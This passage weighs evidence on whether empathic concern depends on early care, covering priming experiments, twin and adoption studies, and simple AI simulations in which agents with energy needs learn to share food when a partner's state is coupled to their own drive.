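Gillath and his colleagues also did a field test of helping at an American university, using data from 2010 and 2011. Near the entrance to a building they hung a poster of either the Picasso drawing or an abstract shape. About 15 yards further on, a research assistant asked passers-by to fill in questionnaires without pay. The shares who agreed were:

security poster: 44 ÷ 8,818 = 0.50%

neutral poster: 38 ÷ 12,501 = 0.30%

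This difference is barely statistically significant, and would not have been if two of the 44 volunteers had walked on. The percentages are also unreliable because one assistant counted everyone who passed, while the other, who invited people to take part, could not speak to everyone in a crowd. About 40% more people passed the neutral poster, so a smaller share of them may have been invited. If the assistant spoke to about the same number of people in both conditions, the right comparison is between 44 and 38 volunteers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

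It is also unclear whether the poster made anyone feel secure. In a separate study of 53 people at the same university, felt security averaged 5.72 out of 7 with the Picasso poster and 5.60 with the abstract one. The difference was significant only after the researchers adjusted for seven other characteristics, including sex and self-esteem. Most people had not noticed the posters. Agreeing to fill in a questionnaire also may not reflect empathic concern, since it helps a researcher who was presumably not in distress.

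Cassidy, Stern and colleagues' experiments about Lisa, the homeless woman, test concern better, although picturing a comforting person protected students' empathy only in the first experiment. Together with the earlier laboratory work, this makes it plausible that a reminder of support can briefly increase concern, at least in some situations, though the poster experiment adds very little to the evidence.

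#### What priming can test

Even a reliable priming effect would support only Mikulincer and Shaver's claim that insecurity holds concern back, not the claim that early care builds it. *The Impact of Repeated Attachment Priming on Paranoia, Mood and Help-Seeking Intentions* describes priming as effective whatever a person's usual attachment style, and reports that the effects of repeated sessions can last for days. If so, adults who had poor early care may still be capable of more concern than they usually show.

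Yet priming also relies on past care. A participant can picture someone who comforts her only if such a person exists, and a drawing of a mother and baby may mean little to someone who was never held. Everyone in these experiments had presumably received some care. To learn whether priming can replace a history of care, researchers would have to try it with people who received almost none, such as adults raised in the worst institutions. If it worked as well for them, early care would look less important.

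### Training compassion directly

The six-week compassion course for adolescents in foster care took a simpler approach, teaching them to care about others without trying to change their relationships. It made no significant difference to their self-rated callous-unemotional traits, and Pasalich and colleagues report no significant difference on any other psychological or social measure.

This is weak evidence that concern has to come from being cared for and cannot be taught. Six weeks is a short time to change a trait, and teenagers who have just spent it learning about compassion may rate themselves more strictly. The Bucharest children, by contrast, had years with their foster families and were rated by their caregivers. A fair comparison would randomly assign similar children to either a compassion course or coaching for their foster parents, with the same number of hours for each. An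 observer who did not know which group each child was in would then watch how the children responded to a person in pain.

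## Twin and adoption studies

The main objection to the family studies is that responsive parents may give their children genes for empathy as well as good care. According to *Examination of promotive and protective effects on early adolescent prosocial behavior*, both processes probably operate when birth parents raise their own children. To find out how much each contributes, researchers need families in which the effects of genes and care can be separated.

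### How twins separate genes from upbringing

Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike in their concern for others than fraternal twins are, genes are the likely reason.

Researchers divide the differences between children into a genetic part (*A*), a shared-environment part (*C*) and a non-shared part (*E*), which add up to 1. Identical twins resemble each other because of all of *A* and *C*, and fraternal twins because of half of *A* and all of *C*:

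identical-twin correlation = *A* + *C*

fraternal-twin correlation = ½*A* + *C*

Suppose the correlation for concern is .50 in identical twins and .30 in fraternal twins. The gap between them is half of *A*, so:

*A* = 2 × (.50 − .30) = .40

*C* = .50 − .40 = .10

*E* = 1 − .50 = .50

*Missing compared to what?* describes this calculation as one of two common methods. The other fits a statistical model to the data.

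*A* is the heritability. A value of .40 means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation among these particular children. It does not mean that 40% of any one child's concern comes from her genes, or that care cannot change it. Genes can also affect concern through care. If some babies are born more sociable and therefore get more attention, which makes them more concerned for others, the heritability estimate includes this effect. The estimate will be too high if parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins for reasons unrelated to the children's own behaviour.

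*C* covers everything other than genes that makes twins alike. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* gives parents' social position and child-rearing style as examples. But child-rearing counts towards *C* only to the extent that it makes the twins similar. If a mother is equally patient with both twins but her patience helps only one, it makes them different and counts towards *E*.

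*E* includes everything that makes identical twins differ, such as an illness, a friendship, or a father who prefers one of them. It also includes measurement error, which can account for most of *E* when researchers watch a toddler for only a minute or two.

### Empathic concern in toddler twins

*The Developmental Origins of a Disposition Toward Empathy* (Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, 2008) reports the largest early study. The researchers followed 409 pairs of twins in Colorado, 230 identical and 179 fraternal, and tested them at 14, 20, 24 and 36 months. At each age, the mother and an examiner each pretended to get hurt, once at home and once in the laboratory, while the other twin was out of sight. For example, the examiner closed her finger in a suitcase, and the mother hurt her knee getting up from the floor. A different observer coded each twin, so a coder's view of one could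 not influence the other's score.

The observers scored concern and "hypothesis testing", or trying to find out what was wrong. The researchers estimated what the four scores (concern and hypothesis testing, each towards mother and examiner) had in common, and called this a general empathy factor. The table gives their estimates for that factor and approximate figures for concern alone, calculated from their results and averaged over mother and examiner. At 36 months, for instance, the factor accounted for 40% of the variation in concern for the mother, and genes accounted for 47% of the variation in the factor, so the genetic part of concern for the mother was .40 × .47, or about .19.

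| Age in months | General factor: *A* | *C* | *E* | Concern alone: *A* | *C* | *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | .00 | .69 | .31 | .09 | .13 | .78 |
| 20 | .00 | .56 | .44 | .00 | .23 | .77 |
| 24 | .34 | .30 | .36 | .17 | .09 | .75 |
| 36 | .47 | .00 | .53 | .18 | .00 | .82 |

The influence of shared environment on the general factor seems to disappear in less than two years, and genetic influence replaces it. This shift is much smaller for concern. Shared environment never explained more than about a quarter of the differences in concern, and much of its large early effect was on inquiry.

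The estimates are also imprecise. At 24 months, the 95% confidence interval for the heritability of the general factor ran from 0 to .74, and the interval for shared environment ran from 0 to .63. Some of the apparent shared-environment effect may have come from the test itself, because both twins watched the same mother pretend to be hurt, and a mother who acted well would have drawn a stronger reaction from both.

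The large non-shared part for concern does not mean that unique experiences explain four fifths of it. A child's concern at home correlated with her concern in the laboratory at only .24 when the mother was the victim and .16 when the examiner was. If two scores correlate at about .2, only a third of the variation in their average is stable:

(2 × .2) ÷ (1 + .2) = .33

The rest of the variation is mood, chance and error. A genetic share of .18 would then account for more than half of the stable differences between the children. This rough calculation suggests that a child's usual level of concern is a good deal more heritable than her reaction on one afternoon.

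Knafo and colleagues also used the average of all four scores to trace the influences over time. Shared environment explained 43% of the differences at 14 months and 9% at 36 months, and all of that 9% came from influences already present at 14 months. These lasting influences could include early caregiving, but they could equally reflect the mother's acting, since she performed at every age.

A smaller study, *Empathy in early childhood* (Knafo, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues, 2009), tested 122 twin pairs aged three and a half, with an examiner as the victim. The heritability of the empathy measures ranged from .19 to .44, and non-shared environment and error explained the rest of the variance.

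Larger studies have had to rely on ratings of prosocial behaviour. Knafo and Plomin (2006), in *Prosocial behavior from early to middle childhood*, used parents' ratings of 9,424 twin pairs. Shared environment accounted for .47 of the variance at age two but only .03 at age seven, while heritability rose from .32 to .61. One parent usually rates both twins, so a parent who thinks all toddlers are sweet would rate the two alike and inflate the early estimate of shared environment. But teachers' ratings also showed little effect of shared environment at seven. By the time children start school, then, most of the resemblance between siblings in helpfulness comes from something other than a common upbringing.

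### Sharing feelings and recognising them

*The genetic and environmental origins of emotional and cognitive empathy* (Abramson, Uzefovsky and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis of twin studies of empathy. Affective empathy had a heritability of 48.3%, compared with 26.9% for cognitive empathy. Shared environment explained 11.9% of the differences in cognitive empathy when researchers measured it with performance tests instead of questionnaires. An earlier meta-analysis, described in *Dopamine D4 receptor polymorphism and sex interact to predict children’s affective knowledge*, put the heritability of empathy overall at 35% and found a negligible effect of shared environment.

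In *Shared Environment Effects on Children's Emotion Recognition*, Schapira, Elfenbein and colleagues (2019) asked 172 pairs of seven-year-old Israeli twins to recognise emotions from faces and voices. Identical twins were no more alike than fraternal twins, which suggests that the children's homes influenced this ability and their genes did not. Families may differ in how much they talk about feelings, as we would expect from Hoffman's theory of reasoning. But with only 59 identical pairs, the study could have missed a modest genetic effect.

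These results fit poorly with the view that care builds concern. Upbringing most clearly affects how well people recognise emotions, while genes most clearly affect how much they share them, which is probably closer to concern. However, measures of affective empathy can also pick up personal distress, so the heritability estimate of 48% may partly reflect inherited differences in how easily people get upset.

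Studies of DNA give a lower figure. *Genome-wide analyses of self-reported empathy* covered 46,861 customers of a genetic testing company who had filled in an empathy questionnaire. Common genetic variants explained about 11% of the differences in their scores, and no single variant had a statistically significant effect. This method misses rare variants, so 11% probably underestimates the total genetic contribution. Nobody has found a gene for empathy, and such a discovery is unlikely if many genes have tiny effects, as with most psychological traits.

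#### How much of the family correlations genes could explain

These estimates allow a rough check on the objection to the family studies. A parent and child share half of the genes that vary, so if a mother's comforting affected her child in no way at all, inheritance alone would produce a correlation of about:

½ × √(heritability of comforting) × √(heritability of concern) × genetic overlap

The overlap is 1 if exactly the same genes influence both traits and 0 if no gene influences both. If both traits are 35% heritable and the overlap is complete, the correlation is ½ × .35 = .175. If the overlap is .5, the correlation is about .09.

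In the Wirral study, mothers' sensitivity to distress correlated at −.27 with their children's callous-unemotional traits. Inheritance could plausibly produce a third to two thirds of a correlation that size, but could produce all of it only if heritabilities were unusually high. This estimate assumes a value for the heritability of comforting and leaves out the child's effect on the mother, which could account for some of the remainder. Wright and colleagues also measured callous-unemotional traits rather than concern.

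### Adopted children and their birth mothers

Adoption separates the two influences more directly, because the birth mother provides the genes and the adoptive mother provides the care. *Heritable and Nonheritable Pathways to Early Callous-Unemotional Behaviors* (Hyde, Waller and colleagues, 2016) studied 561 American children whose adoptive parents took them home at a median age of two days.

To estimate inherited risk, the researchers asked the birth mothers about ten serious antisocial acts, such as breaking and entering or using a weapon. Forty-five per cent reported at least one. To measure care, the researchers filmed adoptive mothers and their 18-month-olds clearing up toys for three minutes, and counted remarks such as "good job" or "thanks for picking that up". They called this positive reinforcement and coded it for 334 of the families. When the children were 27 months old, the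 adoptive mothers rated the children's callous-unemotional behaviour.

Children whose birth mothers had reported more antisocial acts had higher callous-unemotional scores (a standardised effect of .16), although these women had not raised them. Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more had lower scores (−.19). The effect of praise was the same size after the researchers adjusted for the children's callous-unemotional behaviour at 18 months, which makes it less likely that the effect arose because mothers gave more praise to children who were already more affectionate.

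The birth mother's antisocial behaviour predicted her child's callousness when the adoptive mother gave little praise (.24), but hardly at all when the adoptive mother gave a lot (.01). A companion study, *Heritable temperament pathways to early callous-unemotional behaviour* (2016), had a similar result for fearlessness. Fearless birth mothers tended to have fearless children, who then showed more callous-unemotional behaviour, but positive parenting by the adoptive mother weakened this link.

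The measures of genes and care were both crude, so the larger effect for care (.19, compared with .16 for genes) does not show that care matters slightly more. A list of ten crimes is a poor measure of the genes a woman passes on, and the researchers had too little information about birth fathers to include them. Three minutes of tidying is an equally poor measure of how a mother treats her child. Better measurement could make either effect look larger.

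There are three other reasons for caution:

- Birth mothers provide a womb as well as genes. The researchers adjusted for problems in pregnancy and birth, but such adjustments are never complete.
- A toddler who likes tidying up gives his mother more to praise. Adjusting for his earlier callousness does not remove this difference.
- The callousness scale had only five items: no guilt after misbehaving, not changing after punishment, not responding to affection, showing little affection, and showing too little fear. None asks what the child does when someone else is hurt.

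Praise is also closer to warmth than to comforting a distressed child, so the study does not test whether children learn concern from how adults respond to their distress. But it does show that parenting and something like concern can be linked even when parent and child are unrelated, which we would not expect if shared genes explained the link. The Bucharest trial supports the same conclusion.

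### Identical twins whose parents treat them differently

Identical twins have the same genes, so genes cannot explain why a twin who gets more affection than the other grows up less callous. Waller, Hyde and colleagues (2018), in *Parenting Is an Environmental Predictor of Callous-Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, compared 227 identical pairs, many of them from poor families. Mothers and fathers reported how harshly and warmly they treated each twin, and mothers rated each twin's behaviour. The twin who was treated more harshly tended to be more aggressive and to have more callous-unemotional traits, and the twin who got more warmth had fewer of those traits.

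S. Alexandra Burt, one of the researchers, told MSUToday that because the twins have the same DNA, we can be more confident that the differences in parenting affect these traits. That is reasonable, but the study cannot show whether the differences in parenting or in the children's traits came first. Identical twins can differ from birth, for instance because one had worse conditions in the womb, and a mother may find it harder to be warm towards the twin who pushes her away. Mothers also supplied half of the information about parenting and all of the information about the children.

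A larger British study of 2,254 identical pairs, followed from age seven to twelve, suggests that both problems are serious. At seven, parents tended to rate the twin they disciplined more harshly as more callous (*r* = .27), but teachers' ratings showed almost no such link (.07). Harshness at seven was even more weakly correlated with callousness at twelve (.06 for parents' ratings and .02 for teachers'). Once the researchers adjusted for the twins' callousness at seven, harsh discipline did not reliably predict later callousness, although it still predicted slightly more fighting, lying and stealing.

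Dotterer, Burt and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between parental psychopathic traits, parenting, and adolescent callous-unemotional traits*, studied 550 twins with an average age of 14. Differences in parental harshness and warmth were again associated with differences in callous-unemotional traits, but many of the findings disappeared when one person described the parenting and another described the adolescent.

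So the case that harshness makes children callous is fairly weak. The case for warmth is somewhat better, since the British researchers did not measure it, but it rests mostly on parents' reports. None of these studies observed how parents responded when each twin was upset. A study that did so with infant twins, and then tested each child's concern with a staged injury, would be a much better test of the main finding from Orlitsky and colleagues' study of infants.

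### What a small shared-environment estimate can tell us

*Missing compared to what?* describes a meta-analysis of almost 18,000 traits in more than 14 million pairs of twins. On average, genes explained 49% of the differences between people and shared environment explained 17%. In *Fifty Years of Twin Studies*, Stewart-Williams concludes from the meta-analysis that childhood homes do surprisingly little to shape people.

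Some couples are much more patient and responsive than others, and twins mostly get the same parents. If responsive parenting made children more concerned for others, both twins in a responsive home should show more concern than twins in an unresponsive one, and this would appear as a shared environment effect. There is hardly any such effect by the age of three for observed concern, or by seven for prosocial behaviour, so ordinary differences in upbringing seem to matter little.

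This is a strong argument against large effects, but not against the small ones that the family studies found. In the Wirral study, the adjusted effect of sensitivity to distress was .20. Even if that effect is entirely causal and mothers treat both twins alike, it would add only .20² = .04 to the shared-environment estimate. The margin of error on that estimate for a single measure is about ±.3 with the number of twins in the Colorado study. The twin and family results are therefore compatible, as long as responsive parenting isn't taken to explain most of the differences between children.

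Some twin data support a role for parents. In *Parental discipline and affection and children's prosocial behavior* (2006), which covered 9,319 twin pairs, genes largely explained why children whose parents were negative towards them were less prosocial. Shared environment was the main explanation for the link between positive parenting and prosocial behaviour. This fits the idea that difficult children provoke harshness, while affection helps children become more prosocial. The support for an effect of affection is weakened, however, because estimates of shared environment can include the effects of the parents' own genes. A kind mother is equally kind to both twins and passes on genes to both, and comparing identical with fraternal twins cannot fully separate these influences.

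Parents also treat siblings differently. If a father comforts the twin who cries loudly and overlooks the quiet one, any effect counts as non-shared environment, or as genetic if the twins' genes made one louder. Estimates of shared environment can therefore miss some of the effect of parenting, but differences in treatment can't account for a large missing effect. In the British study, parents' ratings of how harshly they disciplined two identical twins correlated at .76, so discipline differed mostly between families. Estimates of shared environment can also miss the effect of care that helps some children more than others. In Hyde and colleagues' study, praise seemed to cancel an inherited risk, and twin studies usually count that kind of interaction between genes and the home as heritability.

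#### Care that nearly every child receives

The more important reply is that twin studies draw on a narrow range of families. More than 90% of the Colorado twins were white, their parents had two years more education than other new parents in the state, and the researchers excluded very small or very premature babies. Nearly all of these children must have had someone who came when they cried. An experience that nearly every child gets produces almost no differences between children, even if every child needs it.

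Suppose that a child who gets almost no individual care ends up two standard deviations less concerned for others than she would otherwise have been. That would be an enormous effect. If *p* is the proportion of such children in a sample, and the other children's scores have a variance of 1, lack of care adds *p*(1 − *p*) × 2² to the variance:

one child in 1,000: .001 × .999 × 4 = .004, or 0.4% of the total

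one child in two: .5 × .5 × 4 = 1, or 50% of the total

Lack of care has the same effect on each deprived child in both samples. A twin study would detect no effect in the first sample, but in the second it would attribute half of all the differences between children to lack of care.

This argument shows that twin studies cannot rule out a need for care, but not that the need exists. The same argument applies to anything that all children experience, such as hunger or gravity. Direct evidence has to come from children who went without care, such as those in the Romanian institutions.

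If care matters because every child needs some minimum of it, then a child whose parents are reasonably attentive may gain little from more attentive ones. The twin studies fit this version of the care theory well, and much better than the version in which each extra bit of comforting makes a child noticeably kinder.

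## AI designs built on vulnerability, and whether they leave out a history of care

Every child who survives infancy has had both needs and some care, so psychologists cannot observe the effect of needs alone. But engineers can build an agent that runs short of energy and has no caregiver, then see whether it comes to help others. Several researchers have proposed AI designs based on such needs, mainly in the hope of making AI safer, and a few have tested them in small simulations.

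### Machines with something to lose

Man and Damasio (2019) argued in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* that an intelligent machine needs a goal of its own, which is to preserve itself. Living things do this through homeostasis, which keeps internal states such as energy or temperature within the range they need to function. A robot could treat a low battery somewhat like hunger and an overheating motor somewhat like a fever. Man and Damasio thought that such a machine might acquire an equivalent of feelings, which would motivate it and help it evaluate its behaviour.

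They wanted to know when machines might "care about what they do or think", which is different from caring about someone else. Rousse (2026) points out in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* that drug cartels also care about their operations. A robot with a stake in keeping its battery charged might care a great deal about reaching the charger but not at all about knocking someone over on the way.

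Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a group that includes Man and Damasio, added concern for others. They argued that most work on artificial empathy teaches machines to recognise emotions or act out suitable responses, and that machines that do this without any affect will tend to behave like sociopaths. They want AI to be vulnerable and fully empathic. In Crable's *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Damasio explains that an empathic AI would have to behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

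It is less clear how a machine would come to do that. Crable describes a version in which certain internal variables represent the machine's health, and undesired actions upset them while good actions steady them. Somebody still has to decide which actions are undesired, so the machine's vulnerability gives it a reason to follow the rules but doesn't determine what they are. Anthony Vaccaro, who co-wrote the 2023 paper, thinks hard-coded behaviour has too many limitations for something like empathy, according to Communications of the ACM. A list of undesired actions would presumably have some of the same limitations.

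In their authors' summaries, these proposals include a fragile body and shared feeling, but not anyone who looks after the machine. Preprints from Christov-Moore's group do describe training inspired by the way empathic concern develops. However, a designer could copy the order in which children's abilities appear, such as contagion before helping, and still leave out what matters most on the received-care view, the adult who comes when the child cries.

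### Two agents and one supply of food

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether agents with needs learn to help each other. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. In the simulation, one agent, the Possessor, has food, while the other, the Partner, has none and cannot act.

Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, where it stays until the agent eats. The Possessor can either EAT, which sets its own energy to High, or PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

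The Possessor learns by trial and error to reduce its drive, a number that measures how far it is from the state it prefers. Yoshida and Man set the drive at −ln(0.95) = 0.051 when energy is High and −ln(0.05) = 2.996 when it is Low. They then compared four conditions:

| Condition | Possessor sees the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts towards the Possessor's |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
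| Cognitive empathy | Yes | No |
| Affective empathy | No | Yes |
| Full empathy | Yes | Yes |

In the last two conditions, the Possessor's drive was:

*D* = *D*(self) + *w* × *D*(partner), with *w* = 0.5

Homeostatic coupling is a design in which another agent's internal state counts towards an agent's own drive. The weight *w* determines how much.

Yoshida and Man trained 20 Possessors in each condition. Possessors without coupling rarely passed food, even if they could see that the Partner was hungry, and their episodes stayed short. Those with coupling kept both agents going much longer. In the affective condition, the Possessor could not see when the Partner needed food, so it passed food often and largely regardless of need. In the full condition, it passed food mainly when the Partner was Low.

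#### A single step worked through

Yoshida and Man do not give the following calculation, but their settings are enough to do it. Suppose the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low. If the Possessor eats, it stays High and the Partner stays Low. If it passes, the Partner becomes High, but the Possessor has a 10% chance of dropping to Low, so its own expected drive is:

0.9 × 0.051 + 0.1 × 2.996 = 0.35

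| Expected drive after one step | EAT | PASS |
|---|---|---|
| Possessor's own | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Partner's | 3.00 | 0.05 |
| Total with *w* = 0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Total with *w* = 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.37 |

Lower is better, so an uncoupled Possessor should eat and a coupled one should pass. To find where the choice changes, let Δ be the difference between the Low and High drives. Passing adds *p*Δ to the Possessor's own expected drive, where *p* is the chance that its energy drops. Eating leaves the Partner hungry, which adds *w*Δ. Passing is therefore better when:

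*w* > *p*

With *p* = 0.1, a weight of 0.11 would be enough, and 0.5 is well above that.

By the same arithmetic, if both agents are Low, passing is better only when *w* is greater than 1, so a Possessor with a weight of 0.5 feeds itself first. The arithmetic also explains the blind feeding in the affective condition. A Possessor that is High but can't see the Partner should pass whenever it estimates more than about an 11% chance that the Partner is Low. The calculation covers only the next step, whereas the trained agents also took later steps into account.

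#### Larger worlds

In a second simulation, the Partner was stuck at one end of a row of five squares, and the food was at the other. To help, the Possessor had to fetch the food, carry it along the row and hand it over. Energy now fell a little at each step, and the episode ended if either agent had far too little energy or far too much.

One version of this simulation also made the Partner's state harder to know. Each agent displayed five numbers that depended on its energy, much like a facial expression. The Possessor learned to read these numbers by comparing its own displays with its own energy, then used what it had learned to read the Partner. On average, both agents survived for about 356 steps with cognitive empathy, 2,147 with affective empathy and 2,625 with full empathy. The last two averages are too imprecise to determine which of those two conditions did better.

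The figure of 356 is about what we would expect if the Partner never ate, since an agent that starts at its ideal level of 0 and loses 0.003 per step reaches the fatal level of −1 after 333 steps. Simply seeing the Partner's state seems not to have helped the Partner.

Unexpectedly, coupled pairs still lasted between about 1,100 and 1,600 steps when the Possessor had not learned to read expressions and so responded to a more or less meaningless signal. Yoshida and Man could not fully explain this, but some of the long survival in this world may come from a general habit of handing over food, with little connection to what the Partner needs.

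### What the simulations can and cannot tell us

These results count against the view that having needs is enough for concern to develop. Yoshida and Man concluded in an earlier version of the work that helping required some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis. But the first simulation could hardly have had a different result. As they point out, eating is always the best way for the Possessor to look after itself. Information about the Partner could not change this, because nothing that happened to the Partner affected the Possessor's drive.

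The Possessor did not even have a selfish reason to prolong the episode by keeping the Partner alive, because a longer episode earned it almost no extra reward. Its reward at each step was the fall in its drive, so its total reward was roughly the drive at the start of the episode minus the drive at the end.

A third simulation was a fairer test, because both agents could move around a field and either might need rescuing. An agent that ran very low on energy could not move, and accidents occasionally left one stranded until the other brought food. This simulation also best fits Yoshida and Man's definition of vulnerability, in which an agent becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. Uncoupled agents did not learn to help, even though keeping a partner alive might have meant getting help later. But they had little opportunity to discover this benefit, because each agent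 had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps and uncoupled pairs died early.

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, repeated the comparison with a simpler agent whose workings are easier to inspect. In a one-step food-sharing task, the agent switched from eating to passing when the coupling weight reached about 0.91. This threshold is much higher than the 0.1 calculated above because the tasks differ in how much the agent gives up by not eating. Coupling lowered the agent's final energy from 0.79 to 0.54 and raised its partner's from 0.19 to 0.44.

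Sanyal then disabled the coupling in an agent that had been helping, and it stopped helping. It also stopped when Sanyal fed it the wrong partner's energy level, so the helping here depended on an accurate signal. Sanyal notes that with a weight of zero, the partner's state could not affect the agent's choices, so the experiment does not rule out observation leading to helping in a more complex system.

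In a longer task, the agent had to carry food down a corridor. When moving and staying alive used little energy, it helped at every weight Sanyal tried from 0.25 to 1. When they used more, it never helped, even at a weight of 1. A coupled agent may have a motive to help and still fail if its own circumstances are too demanding.

### Does the weight need a history?

Yoshida and Man chose the value of *w* before training began. Nobody ever fed the Possessor, so it could not have acquired this value from being fed. In the field simulation, coupled agents fed each other, but this did not change their weights. How much an agent's partner mattered to it therefore did not depend on their history together.

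This leaves out the main question for anyone interested in children, which is why one four-year-old comforts the boy with the hurt knee and another keeps playing. Saying that the first child has a higher *w* only restates the difference. The theories of attachment, regulation and imitation are attempts to explain where a child's *w* comes from, while the simulations start with *w* already set.

The same fact is encouraging for anyone building a machine. An agent with a weight of 0.5 helps its partner without ever having had a carer. If designers can set the weight directly, a history of care may be one way to produce concern rather than a requirement for it. Care must affect a child by changing something in her, and someone who knew exactly what had changed could in principle build the same thing into a machine.

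Copying makes this argument more concrete. Lim and Yalçin (2026) point out in *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* that robots, unlike people, can start from a saved copy of what another robot has learned. If engineers brought up one robot with great care and copied it a thousand times, the copies should behave as it does, although nobody brought any of them up. A defender of the received-care view could reply that the copies have inherited the first robot's history, but even then each new machine would not need a childhood of its own.

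The argument depends on knowing what to build in. In a world with two agents and one kind of food, that is a single number. Nobody can say what the equivalent is for a child who has learned when to hug a friend and when to leave him alone. An upbringing might be the only practical way to produce something that complicated, even if other ways are possible.

#### Letting care change the weight

A designer could also let the weight depend on the care an agent receives. Suppose an agent starts with *w* = 0, and each time it signals distress, the weight moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if someone responds and a tenth of the way towards 0 if nobody does. After ten responses in a row, the weight would be:

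*w* = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

The weight would settle at around 0.5 if others responded half the time, and it would stay at 0 if they never responded. In Yoshida and Man's first simulation, two responses would raise the weight to 0.19, which would be enough to make a well-fed agent share with a hungry partner.

Agents like these would need care to develop concern, but only because their rule raises the weight with each response. A designer could just as easily write a rule that lowers it. So a simulation of this kind could not show whether care builds concern in children. It does show that a history of care can affect only a learner that is already set up to respond to it in the right way.

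### What a fixed weight leaves out

Even if a fixed weight makes an agent help, the agent lacks several things that children seem to get from being cared for, including trust in particular people. A child learns who comes when she cries, whereas the agent treats a generous partner and a greedy one alike. If a partner learned to display hunger when it had plenty of energy, the agent would keep feeding it. But bad treatment would not make the agent callous, and a designer concerned about safety might well prefer that.

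A fixed weight also doesn't help the agent manage distress. Coupling makes a partner's need part of the agent's own discomfort, which seems closer to personal distress than to empathic concern. If so, a coupled agent might escape instead of helping when escape was easier. The agent couldn't escape in Yoshida and Man's first simulation, because the program fed the Partner's true state into the Possessor's drive wherever the Possessor was. But in the version with expressions, the drive depended on what the Possessor saw, so if the Possessor could look away or go into another room, that might reduce its drive with less effort than fetching food.

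This would be easy to test by adding a door to the simulation so that the agent could leave. An agent that kept helping anyway would be closer to having empathic concern. If it left, giving the partner's distress a higher weight would not solve the problem, because the distress would then affect the agent more and strengthen its incentive to leave. On the regulation account, children learn to stay with a distressed person by being comforted themselves.

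Such an agent would also have difficulty understanding beings unlike itself. The Possessor could read the Partner's expressions because both agents turned energy into expressions in exactly the same way. An AI that learned to recognize hunger from its own low battery would get little help from this in understanding a grieving widow. Wyrick (2025), in *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment*, found that small networks playing a cooperative game can come to represent their own distress and another's in similar ways, but there too the players were much alike. Children also find it easier to understand people who resemble them. But they grow up with adults who are bigger, stronger and want different things, so they get early practice in understanding people who differ from them in at least some ways.

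These gaps don't prove that a machine must be cared for to develop concern. An engineer could make the weight depend on how a partner has behaved, limit how far a partner's distress can raise the agent's drive, and train the agent with many kinds of partner. But the more of this the engineer adds, the more the agent's concern depends on its experience with others. That leaves open which experiences it needs, and whether they must include being cared for.

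### Robots and simulations with a caregiver

Some researchers have given an artificial agent a caregiver. The roboticist Minoru Asada has long argued that robots should develop empathy in stages, as children do. *Artificial consciousness* describes his proposal for a robot with a modeled nervous system for pain and a mirroring system that could let it catch another's emotion. In earlier work with Ayako Watanabe and Masaki Ogino, Asada drew on the way parents imitate and exaggerate a baby's expressions. When a caregiver smiles back at a contented baby, the baby can learn to connect a smiling face with feeling good. A machine can learn what faces mean in the same way, but this is closer to cognitive empathy than to concern.

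Lola Cañamero and Antoine Hiolle built robots that come closer to attachment theory. Their robot explored unfamiliar objects, and too much novelty raised an internal variable called arousal. The robot could then seek out a person, whose attention or touch lowered its arousal. They compared a "needy" version with an "independent" one, and later let a robot move between the two depending on its caregiver's responsiveness. This is a simple model of coregulation, and it recalls Ainsworth's idea that avoidant infants have learned not to ask for comfort. Cañamero and Hiolle studied how the robots explored and learned, but not whether a well-comforted robot would comfort anyone else.

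Lim and Yalçin describe a robot that Lim built with Hiroshi Okuno. It had physical states that could go wrong, a central component that judged them as good or bad, and human caregivers who praised, scolded and comforted it. Lim included the caregivers for authenticity. She compares a robot with pre-programmed reactions to a theme park castle, which has the right towers but would be more convincing if craftsmen had built it by the original methods. Her argument concerns whether people would accept the robot's empathy as real. Even if they didn't, the robot could still reliably help someone who had fallen over.

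#### A simulated parent and infant

Tsubamoto and Horii (2026), in *Dynamic Representational Synchrony through Collective Predictive Coding*, simulated a parent and infant who together regulate the infant's energy and temperature. The infant senses its own state but does not know what will help. The parent knows how feeding, warming and sleep affect the body but has to learn what the infant's signals mean.

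At each turn, one of them proposes an action and the other accepts or rejects it. The chance of acceptance is:

the listener's probability for the new proposal ÷ its probability for the current one

or 1 if that ratio is greater than 1. Suppose sleep is the current choice and the infant proposes feeding. If the parent gives sleep a probability of .6 and feeding .2, it accepts with a probability of .2 ÷ .6, or one in three. Neither agent needs access to the other's internal state.

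The infant stayed closest to its ideal state when the two negotiated like this. It did less well when the parent always decided, and worst when the infant always did. The two agents' estimates of the infant's state also matched well before either had finished learning. This model of comforting is more detailed than any theory in psychology because it specifies what each agent knows and has to learn.

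The simulation still does not extend to concern for others. It has no third agent that the infant could help, and the infant learns only what various actions do to its own body. The parent's concern does not come from a history of care either. Tsubamoto and Horii gave both agents the same preference for the infant's comfort, assuming that biology supplies it.

#### A network that brings up another network

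*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) tests how an artificial "child" treats others after its upbringing. In the simulated world, people become thirsty and ask for water, and the child network must bring it within two steps. The child would get more reward by continuing its own task, which Balogh compares to a child playing a video game. If the water is poisoned, the child must replace it first.

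During the upbringing, a "mother" network judges each action the child proposes. If the action would harm someone, the mother network stops the child and takes the right action instead, and the child earns no further reward from that attempt. The child learns to reproduce these judgements. After the mother network is removed, the child can choose only actions that the learned judgements permit, however rewarding the others may be. Children with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. In a similar task about speech, they completed all 270 episodes without saying anything harmful.

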